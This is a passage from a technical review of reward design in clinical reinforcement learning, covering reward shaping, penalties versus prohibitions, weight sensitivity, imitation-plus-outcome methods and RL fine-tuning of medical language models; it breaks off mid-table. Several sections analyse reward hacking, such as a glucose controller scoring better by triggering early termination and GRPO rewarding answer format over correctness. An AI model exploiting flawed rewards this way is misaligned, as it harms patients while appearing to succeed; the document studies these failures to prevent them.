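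Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't repair a bad reward. Xu and colleagues recognise that the guarantee is only as good as the underlying reward, and they use the formula for a different purpose. They leave survival out of the reward and make the change in potential the main part of it:

reward = γΦ(*s*′, *t* + 1) − Φ(*s*, *t*) − λ*C*(*a*)

*C*(*a*) is a penalty for the amount of treatment, and λ sets its weight. A language model writes the code for the reward, including the potential, and the researchers use survival only to choose between candidate rewards. The potential also shrinks with time *t* to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

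The 1999 proof doesn't cover this design, because the design has no underlying reward to which the shaping is added. With γ close to 1, the total depends on the patient's condition when the record ends, the length of the stay, and the doses. Suppose the potential is the patient's health score multiplied by 0.9 on day two and by 0.5 on day seven. A patient who leaves on day two with a score of 6 then adds 5.4 to the total, while one who leaves on day seven fully recovered, with a score of 10, adds 5.0. A model that only sets doses can't discharge patients, but one that also advised on discharge could get a higher total by recommending it too early.

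Length of stay causes this problem in simpler rewards too. Zhao warns that rewarding short stays can encourage premature discharge. The OVISS reward for vasopressin had the opposite problem, because it gave a point for each hour survived in intensive care. Days alive and out of hospital, the main outcome of the ARISE FLUIDS trial, is a better measure because an early discharge does not improve the score if the patient soon returns or dies.

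Policies trained on Xu and colleagues' rewards scored higher than clinicians' practice on all three tasks. In sepsis, the best version scored −12.4, compared with −54.5 for clinicians and −45.3 for a policy trained only on survival. In dialysis, policies trained on the new reward and on survival scored almost the same, at −34.7 and −35.0, with wide intervals around both. The researchers calculated these scores from old records, using another reward written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The scores show that the policies do well by a second machine-written measure of good care, but not whether more patients would live.

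### The burden of treatment

A reward can also fail because it leaves out a treatment's side effects and the effort and money it requires of the patient. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, studied patients who took traditional Chinese herbal medicine to keep their bowel disease under control. At each visit, doctors could prescribe a reduced, standard or intensified course. The reward measured the gain in remission by the next visit.

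| Policy | Estimated average reward |
|---|---|
| Always intensify | 0.864 |
| Learned policy with a penalty for burden | 0.552 |
| Clinicians | 0.063 |
| Random choice | 0.061 |
| Always standard | −0.002 |
| Always reduce | −0.669 |

By this measure, the best policy is to intensify treatment for everybody. Li and colleagues reject it because patients with quiet disease would take more medicines than they need, including one, Indigo naturalis, that requires safety monitoring. Their learned policy instead chooses the treatment with the highest value of

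*Q*(*s*, *a*) − κ *b*(*a*) *g*(*s*)

*Q* is the expected reward, *b* is the burden of the treatment, *g* is larger when the disease is quieter, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose intensifying treatment adds 0.3 to the expected reward and one unit of burden. If the disease is quiet and *g* is 1, the policy intensifies treatment unless κ exceeds 0.3. If the disease is active and *g* is 0.2, it intensifies treatment unless κ exceeds 1.5.

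The penalty lowers the policy's score in the table, so a developer who ranked policies by that score would choose the policy Li and colleagues consider unacceptable. Their own policy still recommends intensified treatment at 47% of visits by the third of patients with the least bowel inflammation. Whether that is too often depends on κ, which they describe as tunable.

There is also reason to doubt the clinicians' score, which is almost the same as the score for random choice. Clinicians may have been weighing burdens that the reward leaves out. The estimates also come from a model fitted to old records, in which sicker patients received more intensive treatment.

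### Why a large penalty is not a prohibition

Some results are so bad that developers want a policy never to cause them. For example, too much insulin can lower a diabetes patient's glucose far enough to cause seizures or death. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes an insulin controller whose reward falls by 15,000 points if predicted glucose drops to 39 mg/dL or below.

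Glucose controllers need protection against rewards that favor dangerous glucose levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) uses a reward that is always negative and falls further as glucose moves away from a safe level. The simulation ends when glucose becomes dangerous, so a program can get the highest total by making that happen as soon as possible. With one reading every five minutes, a day has 288 readings. If reasonable control loses an average of 5 points per reading, the total for a full day is −1,440. If glucose instead reaches a dangerous level after ten readings that lose 50 points each, the total is −500, a better score.

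A penalty of 15,000 would reverse that ranking for a one-day simulation. But over 20 days, reasonable control would lose 28,800 points without discounting, and the early disaster would again score higher. How large the penalty must be depends on the length of the simulation and the scale of the rest of the reward.

Even a penalty large enough to prevent deliberate disasters can be outweighed by small gains across many patients. If a more aggressive insulin policy gained an average of 15 points per patient from better control, that would offset an extra 0.1% chance of a 15,000-point penalty for dangerously low glucose. Among 10,000 patients, that is ten more people with dangerously low glucose. Multiplying the penalty by ten would still allow one, and it could make the policy so cautious that many patients' glucose stayed too high.

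Zhao advises against writing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the model can still violate them when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, developers can instead remove penicillin from the model's options, so that the model cannot choose it whatever the expected benefit.

Developers can forbid an action outright, but they can't forbid a result in the same way. Glucose also depends on meals, exercise and illness, so no list of permitted doses can guarantee that it never falls to 39. Developers can instead limit the probability of low glucose and choose the best policy within that limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) uses a separate score that counts only low glucose, alongside the general reward for good control. Developers can then reject any policy that makes low glucose more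 common, however much it improves control otherwise. Zhao cautions that a limit on the average may not be enough when a rare failure is severe, and that such cases may also need fixed rules on actions and a clinician with authority to intervene.

### Choosing the weights

Most clinical rewards combine several goals, and someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Xu and colleagues cite work by Roggeveen and colleagues showing that small changes in the weights can greatly change the policy. The OVISS result lost statistical significance when its researchers weighted the parts of the reward equally. Zhao argues that checking how the policy changes with the reward should be a primary analysis.

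For the blood marker, the analysis consists of repeating the comparison over a range of weights:

| Weight on death (*w*) | A | B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | B |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.15 | B |
| 12.5 | −0.40 | −0.40 | Tie |
| 20 | −1.00 | −1.15 | A |
| 100 | −7.40 | −9.15 | A |

The most useful number to report is the weight at which the recommendation changes, because readers can compare it with the weight they would choose. That number is uncertain. With 1,000 patients on each treatment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in deaths would run from about 0.5 percentage points fewer with B to 4.5 more. At the upper end, the recommendation changes at a weight of 5.6. At the lower end, B is better at any weight. A sensitivity analysis that varied only *w* would not show this uncertainty.

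For a policy with many decisions, developers have to retrain the model with each set of reward weights and compare the recommendations as well as the scores. Scores from different rewards aren't comparable, so developers also need to estimate deaths, complications, days in hospital and similar results separately for each policy. Zhao concludes that if modest changes in the weights lead to very different treatment, the study has found a problem with the reward specification and hasn't identified a best policy.

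Developers can also try to correct a reward by asking people which results they prefer. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained a policy on a flawed reward. They then collected preferences between simulated patients' results under that policy and under a reference policy, and used them to learn a correction. In the diabetes simulator, where the flawed reward again put cost ahead of health, training on the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference. But when they trained on it for much longer, performance eventually deteriorated, so the correction hadn't removed every error. A computer also generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, whereas real patients and doctors may disagree about what the true reward is.

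They may disagree because they bear different consequences. One patient might accept a higher risk of death in exchange for fewer years of disability, and another might not. A hospital might count bed-days as a cost, though neither patient cares about them. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use each patient's stated preferences to balance survival against quality of life, and others that offer several treatments with nearly equal expected reward so that patients and doctors can choose among them on other grounds. The second approach helps only when the treatments have similar expected rewards under the original reward. With *w* at 1, A would be too far behind B to be offered, however much a patient wanted to avoid the extra risk of death.

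Templin and colleagues' own method combines the views of a community and of physicians, using a single number, alpha, to set how much each group counts. In their simulations, the program learned alpha from feedback, giving physicians more weight as the community's feedback became noisier and the community more weight as physicians' feedback became more biased. This is a reasonable way to combine two imperfect measurements of the same thing, but it is less suitable when the groups want different things, because people who express their wishes inconsistently would then have less say in their own care. Making alpha visible at least lets people argue about it. Zhao similarly recommends that developers record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

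### The objective hidden in clinicians' choices

Imitation training needs no written reward, but supporters of outcome training can argue that a model that copies clinicians also copies their aims, which may not have been the patient's benefit. One doctor might prescribe treatment B because the hospital earns more from it. Another might prescribe it because they fear a lawsuit over an uncontrolled marker, which the record would show, more than one over a death that nobody would trace to the drug. A third might prescribe it out of habit. A model trained on their choices would recommend B, and there would be no stated *w* for anyone to question.

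Some researchers try to work out the hidden reward through inverse reinforcement learning. Templin and colleagues explain that this method assumes clinicians' decisions come close to maximising some reward, and looks for the reward that explains those decisions. If doctors know the results of both treatments and choose B, the calculation gives a *w* below 12.5. It would give the same answer for all three doctors, even if each of them would say that a life is worth far more than 12 blood tests. Because the estimate is based only on what they did, it can't separate their medical judgement from payment, fear or habit.

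Payment isn't always the main influence. The mix of over-testing and under-testing in the heart attack study, for instance, pointed to misjudged risk.

The history of CAST partly supports the reply. Before the trial, doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and a model trained on their prescriptions would have recommended the same drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Holman's argument that this was a case of massive sponsorship bias, due in large part to the drug industry's financial interests. If Holman is right, an imitation model would have reproduced both a mistaken proxy and the effects of the marketing behind it.

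A model that copies doctors in their usual proportions gives a harmful drug about as often as they do, but one that maximises a proxy can do far more harm than they did. In the diabetes simulator, training on cost made the health score about eight times as bad as under the existing policy. But a written reward is much easier to examine than doctors' unstated aims, because people can read it, object to its weights and repeat the analysis with different ones. For the heart drugs, it took a randomised trial that counted deaths to show that the usual practice was wrong.

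## Combining imitation with outcomes, and checking advice that departs from practice

Many developers train a model on both clinicians' choices and patients' outcomes, so that each can limit the errors of the other. Their methods use the two in different ways.

### Copying only the patients who did well

The simplest way to combine imitation with outcomes is to exclude patients who died from the training data and train the model to imitate the treatments clinicians gave the survivors.

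In the invented example, 83 of the 100 patients survived, 56 on treatment A and 27 on B. A model trained only on the survivors gives B a probability of 33% instead of 30%, and it still recommends A if it always picks the most common treatment. Excluding the patients who died multiplies each treatment's share by its survival rate, so a modest difference in survival can't outweigh a large difference in popularity. The method works better when success is rare. If only 10% of patients survived on A and 30% on B, seven patients would survive on A and nine on B, and the model would recommend B.

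In the two-decision example, 80 patients got worse after treatment D. Sixteen of the 20 who received the rescue drug survived, as did 24 of the 60 whose doctors waited. Most survivors had doctors who waited, so the model would recommend waiting, even though the survival rate was twice as high with the drug.

Luck is a bigger problem in long stays, which involve many decisions. If a model copies only the care of patients who survived, it may copy one badly chosen dose along with a survivor's 17 other doses, and it learns nothing from 18 sound decisions made for a patient who died. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, criticise earlier sepsis models for treating every decision in a survivor's stay as good and every decision before a death as bad. Similar treatments for similar patients can then get opposite labels. Offline reinforcement learning can combine useful parts of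 several imperfect cases instead of keeping or discarding each case whole, as *Expert or not?* (2025) notes.

Differences between the patients given each treatment also bias the filter. If doctors gave B mostly to patients who looked well, deleting the records of patients who died raises B's share even when A is the better treatment, because more of the patients on B were going to survive anyway.

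### A penalty for leaving clinicians' doses

Another approach keeps every patient and adds an imitation term to outcome training. The best-known version is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made by adding behaviour cloning to an existing reinforcement-learning method called TD3. The program looks for the policy π that maximises the average over the records of

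λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²

π(*s*) is the dose the policy would give, and *a* is the dose the patient received. The first term favours doses with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the dose the patient received. At λ = 0 the policy is trained only to imitate clinicians, and a larger λ gives the estimated outcomes more influence.

Suppose doctors give patients in some state an average of 10 units of a drug, and the model estimates that 20 units would be best, with the value falling by *k* times the square of the distance from 20. The policy then gives

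(10 + 20λ*k*)/(1 + λ*k*) units

The policy's dose is 12 units when λ*k* is 0.25, 15 when it is 1, and 18 when it is 4. A small λ limits the harm if the estimate of 20 is wrong, but gives up most of the benefit if it is right. The penalty can also pull the policy toward a dose that nobody uses. For example, if half the doctors give nothing and half give 20 units, it pulls the policy toward their average of 10.

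The size of *Q* depends on the reward's scale, so changing the reward for survival from 1 to 100 would make the imitation term too small to have much effect. Fujimoto and Gu prevent this by setting λ to a constant, α, divided by the average size of *Q*. They used α = 2.5. On some tasks, performance fell when they lowered α to 1, which favors imitation, or raised it to 4, which favors reinforcement learning.

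Fujimoto and Gu ran their tests on 15 datasets from simulated robots. TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 764 for conservative Q-learning and 595 for imitation. But they found that policies trained only on old data, including their own, could do well on average and still fail badly in some attempts. They warn that this casts doubt on using such methods where safety is critical.

In medicine, researchers have mostly tried TD3+BC on simulated diabetes patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) tested it and two other offline methods on 30 virtual patients. Offline learning raised the time spent in the healthy glucose range from 61.6% with the best existing controller to 65.3%, with no increase in low glucose. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), TD3+BC did better than the policy that produced its data on every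 measure except glucose variability.

A model can also be kept close to a policy other than the clinicians'. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes an insulin controller whose penalty uses the dose a safe controller would give instead of the recorded dose. Patients can then adjust how far their own preferences move the policy away from the safe controller.

The weight on imitation is hard to choose. According to *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), it has to be high enough to stop overestimated values from spreading and low enough to let the policy improve on the behavior in the data. With a simulator, developers can try several weights and keep the best. A hospital would have to choose by off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for the policies that depart most from practice.

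### Working out what clinicians valued

Inverse reinforcement learning also takes the goal from clinicians, by inferring a reward from their choices. The common maximum-entropy version assumes that the probability of clinicians choosing a course of treatment rises exponentially with its reward. The program adjusts the reward until the courses it predicts resemble the recorded ones.

For the 100 patients, this makes A's reward higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The calculation doesn't use survival, so A is ranked above B even though more of the patients on B lived. When the records cover a series of decisions, they also show how patients' conditions changed after each treatment, and the inferred reward can reveal which conditions clinicians were trying to reach.

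Unrecorded information distorts the result. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians may have seen things that aren't in the data. A doctor who withholds fluid because the patient's lungs sound wet can then appear to be making a mistake, or to care less about blood pressure than other doctors do.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used an inferred reward to find poor decisions and remove them from the training data. They studied 4,488 intensive care patients with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. They inferred a reward from the treatment of all the patients, calculated how far the expected reward of the clinician's choice fell below that of the best available choice at each step, and averaged these shortfalls over each stay. In the main analysis, they dropped the half of stays with the largest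 average shortfalls and inferred the reward again from the rest.

This method removes whole stays, assuming that a stay with some visibly poor decisions probably contains others. It scores decisions by their expected results, so it doesn't penalize a clinician for a good decision followed by bad luck.

Removing the low-scoring stays changed the expected reward more in sepsis than in hypotension, but in sepsis the change didn't differ significantly between groups of patients. In hypotension, Black patients stood to gain more than white patients from treatment closer to the consensus, patients on Medicaid more than those on Medicare, and single patients more than married ones. The average differences were about 0.01, on a scale where the reward for a state runs from −1 to 1. Bovenzi and colleagues say in their introduction that the racial difference was in sepsis, but their statistical tests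 found it in hypotension.

It isn't clear that the removed stays contained worse care. In both diseases, patients in those stays were no more or less likely to die in hospital than patients in the stays that were kept. The gains are estimates from old records, measured with a reward inferred from the same doctors' choices, so they mainly reflect agreement with the majority. If most doctors make the same mistake, this method removes the stays in which doctors got it right. In the sepsis data, it also removed Hispanic and Latino patients' stays more often than other patients', which leaves less evidence about how to treat Hispanic and Latino patients.

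### Smart Imitator

With clinicians' help, Perera and colleagues wrote rules that identify clearly bad steps by what happened to the patient next. Under one sepsis rule, a step is bad if the patient's SOFA score then rose, lactate rose to at least 4 mmol/L, and mean blood pressure was below 70 or above 80. Another rule counts how many of three signs of deterioration follow a step and marks the step as bad if the count is above the average for similar patients. That comparison is fairer to doctors whose patients would have got worse on any treatment. For diabetes, a step is bad if both glycated haemoglobin and fasting glucose rose by the next visit.

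Smart Imitator then trains in two phases:

1. The program learns a "bad" policy by copying the bad steps and a "good" policy from the remaining steps. Two additional networks push the good policy toward the remaining steps and away from the bad ones. A third policy copies an even mixture of good and bad.
2. The program applies all three policies to the records of other patients. It looks for a reward under which the good policy's choices have the highest total and the bad policy's the lowest, then uses Q-learning to find a policy that maximises this reward.

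Clinicians supply the examples and the rules, and short-term measurements determine which examples are bad. Training does not use patients' survival. The final policy can also go beyond the treatments it learned from, because it maximises a reward instead of copying steps.

The researchers tested the method on records of 12,305 intensive care patients with sepsis and 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes at a Singapore hospital.

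| | Clinicians | Best other method | Smart Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: died | 21.4% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Sepsis: effective sample size | 37,915 | 1,266 | 860 |
| Diabetes: high glycated haemoglobin | 73.6% | 66.4% | 58.2% |
| Diabetes: effective sample size | 5,452 | 282 | 302 |

The figures for both learned methods are off-policy estimates, and neither method was used to treat patients. The sepsis estimate effectively uses 2.3% of the treatment steps in the test records. To estimate deaths, Perera and colleagues grouped recorded stays by expected reward and calculated the death rate in each group. Healthier patients tend to have higher expected rewards, so groups with high expected rewards can have low death rates even if treatment made no difference.

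As with the AI Clinician, new doses of fluid and vasopressor are unlikely to save as many patients as estimated. Smart Imitator also recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Perera and colleagues cite trial evidence for this, but the later ARISE FLUIDS trial found no benefit from earlier vasopressors and less fluid. Deaths were usually lowest where doctors' doses matched the policy's, but even random recommendations can produce that pattern.

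Perera and colleagues argue that the design reduces bias from unrecorded factors, but it is hard to see how, because their rules use only recorded measurements. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked sicker than their measurements suggested, more of those patients would deteriorate, and the rules would attribute the deterioration to the drug.

### How staying close limits the damage from a wrong reward

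Penalties like the one in TD3+BC guard mainly against overestimated values. Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined reward hacking by comparison with an existing policy, proved that staying near that policy can also guard against a flawed reward. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true benefit under the existing policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under that policy, they showed that

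true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy moves from the existing one. It is calculated by dividing how often each combination of state and treatment occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the existing one, averaging these ratios over the new policy's patients, and subtracting 1. If the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term, the true benefit must have risen. That term is the penalty for moving away from the existing policy, and it grows as the correlation weakens.

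In the blood marker example, doctors gave treatment B to 10% of patients. If marker control and survival are counted as part of the recorded state, the correlation between them was only 0.12. Giving B to everybody would raise marker control by 0.46 standard deviations, but χ² would be 9 and the square-root term 2.98, so the formula does not guarantee that patients would benefit. The right-hand side is largest when doctors keep giving B to exactly 10% of patients.

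That choice keeps deaths at 8.2% instead of letting them rise to 10%. It also gives up the small improvement to 8.0% from giving everybody A. And it would block a move to B even if B saved lives, unless the marker's correlation with survival were about 0.99.

Simulations show how much the penalty can improve or worsen results. The table shows the earlier glucose results alongside those from a simulated pandemic in which a policy sets the level of lockdown. Scores measure the true reward, and higher is better.

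| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Trained on flawed reward, best penalty | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the disaster in both simulations. The policy achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only 21% in the pandemic simulation. These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, and a hospital wouldn't know the true reward.

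Results also depend on what the penalty measures. In the glucose simulator, penalising unusual doses at each glucose level, while ignoring which levels patients reached, did no better than the existing policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the earlier guarantee weak against the worst possible true reward. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their tests, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But developers still have to assume a value for the correlation, and neither guarantee covers treatments that the existing policy never uses. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward for such treatments could be arbitrarily bad, because the records contain no information about them.

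Keeping a model close to existing practice is least attractive when that practice is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed a method for situations in which no good reference policy exists, using people's preferences to repair the reward.

### When the model disagrees with doctors

Advice that matches what a doctor would have done is easy for the doctor to check but changes little for the patient, though it may still help a tired or inexperienced doctor. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, clinicians rated an imitation model's suggested diagnoses about as highly as real clinicians' decisions, without knowing which were which. This is good evidence that the suggestions are plausible, but a model could get similar ratings while repeating a mistake that most clinicians make.

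A US survey applies a similar test to treatment. According to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025), about 350 critical care clinicians are to review cases of sepsis and lung failure, judge whether each recommendation came from a clinician or from AI, and rate its safety and appropriateness. If the AI recommended a treatment better than usual practice, clinicians might recognize more easily that it came from AI and rate it as less appropriate.

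Advice that departs from practice could be a discovery or an error, and it may not be possible to tell which from the advice alone. Several kinds of evidence can help.

Developers can check for overlap by counting how many similar patients received the recommended treatment. If 20 of 80 did, the records contain some evidence about the treatment in such patients, but if none did, the recommendation is an extrapolation.

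**Agreement across hospitals.** If a treatment looks better in the separate records of several hospitals, its advantage is less likely to be due to chance or to one hospital's way of recording data. But if doctors everywhere reserve the treatment for stronger patients, it will look better in every hospital's records. The evidence is more convincing if similar patients do better at hospitals that use the treatment more often for reasons unrelated to the patients' health, as in the comparison of emergency department shifts.

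A hospital can run the model silently on current patients, without showing anyone its advice, as the AI Clinician's team planned. The hospital can then see how often the model disagrees with doctors and whether missing or delayed data produce absurd doses, but not what would have happened to patients if doctors had followed the advice. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened outcomes in use.

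Assigning patients at random is the most direct test of a model's advice, but the number of patients needed depends on the trial's design. Suppose 20% of patients die, the model disagrees with doctors about one patient in five, and following its advice would cut those patients' risk from 20% to 15%. A trial that randomised everybody would need about 24,600 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the overall fall in deaths, from 20% to 19%. A trial that randomised patients only when the model and the doctor disagreed would need about 900 per group. If doctors followed the advice only half the time, the second trial would need about 3,800 per group.

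### How doctors respond to treatment advice

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for patients described on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the factors behind it.

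AI suggestions shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with doses for the same patients without advice. Suggestions with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml an hour, so explanations had no detectable added effect. Seeing other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, so such ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps.

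Some doctors said the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that a model may be valuable because it finds patterns doctors don't recognise. An explanation of a real discovery could therefore look implausible too. The doctors also rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than observational evidence when deciding whether to use such a system.

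In Festor and colleagues' simulated intensive care room, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, doctors with the same rates would stop about 34 of every 100 recommendations, 26 of them safe, and would miss about two unsafe ones.

Physicians asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before receiving the advice and in 57% after receiving unsafe advice, and junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones. When a researcher playing the nurse argued against the physician's decision, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe recommendation they had initially stopped.

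The experiment had to define "unsafe" by what experts would reject. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The results therefore show how well physicians recognise extreme departures from accepted practice, but not whether they can recognise a departure that would help. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma": a system may improve outcomes on average but sometimes give poor advice, without indicating which advice is poor.

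### Judging the steps or the result

When training a model or checking a finished one, supervisors can judge its individual steps, such as how it interprets a blood test or why it prefers a drug, or they can judge it by what happens to patients. Penn LDI's *In the Loop or On the Loop*, an account of a 2025 symposium, describes a related choice between having clinicians control each final decision and having them give up some control and oversee the system.

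The first reason to judge steps is that a patient's survival is weak evidence about any one decision. Bovenzi and colleagues argue that outcomes alone can't separate good decisions from bad ones, because patients don't reach clinicians at random. A reviewer who sees that a model has confused two patients' potassium results can correct the mistake immediately, without waiting for enough deaths to reveal it. The reviewer also learns what needs fixing, which can't be learned from a poor survival rate.

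The main objection is that reviewers have to know what a good step looks like. Emergency doctors who gave too much weight to chest pain would probably have approved a model's reasoning for doing the same. Before the CAST trial, a cardiologist could have approved every step of an argument for using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, but the trial showed that the drugs killed patients. Reviewers with the same beliefs would also have marked down a model that advised against the drugs. Steps that each look acceptable can also add up to harm, as when a policy gives slightly too little insulin at every decision.

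Judging a model by patients' outcomes avoids these problems because nobody has to know in advance which treatment is best or why it works. But it requires many patients, a fair comparison and an outcome that matters to patients. Without all three, a model can look good because of chance, because its patients were healthier to begin with, or because it improved a blood test result without improving patients' health.

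Some methods combine imitation with outcomes. Smart Imitator labels individual steps using the patient's next measurements. This gives feedback within hours, but the measurements are a proxy for the patient's eventual outcome.

Whether to judge a recommendation by review or by patients' outcomes depends on what doctors already know. A reviewer can reject penicillin for an allergic patient just by reading the recommendation, and waiting for the outcome would be indefensible. But no reviewer can tell from a model's reasoning whether to add vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or 0.37 µg/kg/min, because doctors don't know which is better. Settling that requires a randomised trial that compares death rates.

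## Language models trained on physicians' answers, graded answers and simulated patients

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing one. Developers first train it on a very large amount of general text. They can then train it further, or fine-tune it, on medical text such as physicians' notes or replies to patients. Fine-tuning on this text is imitation training. It uses the same log loss as training on treatment choices, but the model predicts the physician's next word instead of the clinician's next treatment.

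In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The score may depend on whether the answer names the correct diagnosis, how well it meets a rubric, or how well the model handled a conversation with a simulated patient. As in outcome training, the model learns to maximise a reward, but here the reward is usually based on someone's opinion of the answer. None of the systems below was rewarded according to the health of real patients it had advised.

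### Five answers to one question

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, used a variant of it to train a small language model on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Their reward for one answer is

10 × accuracy + reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

Accuracy is 1 if the model picks the right option and 0 if it doesn't. The reasoning score is 1 if the answer separates analysis from conclusion in the required format, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers to the analysis. Consistency is the share of the text that is usable, so it falls if the model switches to another language. A perfect answer scores 12.

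One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes five answers to the same question, sampling its words so that the answers differ.
2. A program calculates the reward for each answer.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the five and divides by their standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its original version.
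5. The adjusted model goes on to the next question.

Suppose the five answers score as follows, all with full marks for consistency:

| Option chosen | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct, refers back | 12 | +0.91 |
| Right | Correct, refers back | 12 | +0.91 |
| Right | Incorrect | 10.5 | +0.60 |
| Wrong | Correct, refers back | 2 | −1.16 |
| Wrong | Correct, doesn't refer back | 1.5 | −1.27 |

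The average is 7.6 and the standard deviation is 4.81. The model learns from whichever of its own attempts scored best, so nobody had to write an example answer. This is the main practical difference from fine-tuning.

Because the advantage is relative to the group, the weight of 10 on accuracy does not always prevent training from reinforcing a wrong answer. On a hard question, all five answers may be wrong. If four earn 1.5 and the fifth earns 2 for referring back to its analysis, the four each have an advantage of −0.5 and the fifth has +2. That is more than twice the advantage of the best correct answers in the table.

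### What an exam can reward

Gu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, faithfulness and completeness, but during training they checked only accuracy against a fact. The reward for faithfulness and completeness depends on the layout of the answer, so a conclusion that refers back to an invented laboratory result earns the same half point as a conclusion that refers back to a real result.

The original model answered 42.0% of the licensing-exam test questions correctly. Training it with a simpler reward, for correct answers and basic format, raised this to 50.4%, and using the full reward instead raised it to 52.4%. Gu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model first on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger language model. This added less than one percentage point on the exam, bringing the scores to 51.1% with the simpler reward and 53.1% with the full reward. It helped more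 on a set of Indian medical entrance questions, where the model trained with the full reward scored 58.1% with the fine-tuning and 55.1% without it.

Other language models counted the claims in each answer. On the licensing exam, accurate and relevant claims roughly doubled, from 6.4 per answer in the original model to 13.0 in the final one. Unsupported claims also rose, from 0.69 to 0.76 per answer, but fell in proportion to the accurate and relevant ones.

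Answering an exam question is also very different from assessing a patient, because somebody has already collected the history, chosen which findings to mention and reduced the possible answers to four or five. Examiners decide which option is correct.

### Rubrics written with hindsight

Most questions that arise on a hospital ward have no answer key. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tried to make one from what happened later in each patient's stay. They took hospital admissions from a large public set of records and cut each one at a random point. The model in training receives only the part before the cut. A second language model receives the whole admission and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. The question must be answerable from the earlier part, and at least one later event must support the reference answer.

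Each criterion in the rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points. The reward is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive points in the rubric and limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for suspecting a blood clot in the lung, 6 for checking kidney function before a scan and 4 for explaining the urgency, and subtracts 10 for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. An answer that suspects the clot and explains the urgency earns 14/20, or 0.7. If it also recommends the drug, it earns 4/20, or 0.2.

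Hindsight lets the rubric reward a diagnosis that the patient's doctors missed at first. For example, if a scan found a clot a day after the record shown to the model ends, the rubric can reward the model for already suspecting it. A model trained to imitate the doctors' notes from the first day would learn to miss the clot.

Hindsight adds much less for treatment, because the later record mostly shows what clinicians did next. If they raised the dose of a drug and the patient went home, the record can't show whether a lower dose would have worked as well. Nagar and colleagues also excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later record would be an example of successful care. This has the same weaknesses as copying only the treatment of patients who survived. They describe their rewards as "anchored in true causal outcomes", but without comparing treatments,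 they can't tell whether a treatment caused a good outcome.

Their study does include a direct comparison of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained two language models each way on the same data and scored them with rubrics on admissions kept out of training:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 75.3% | 27.0% |
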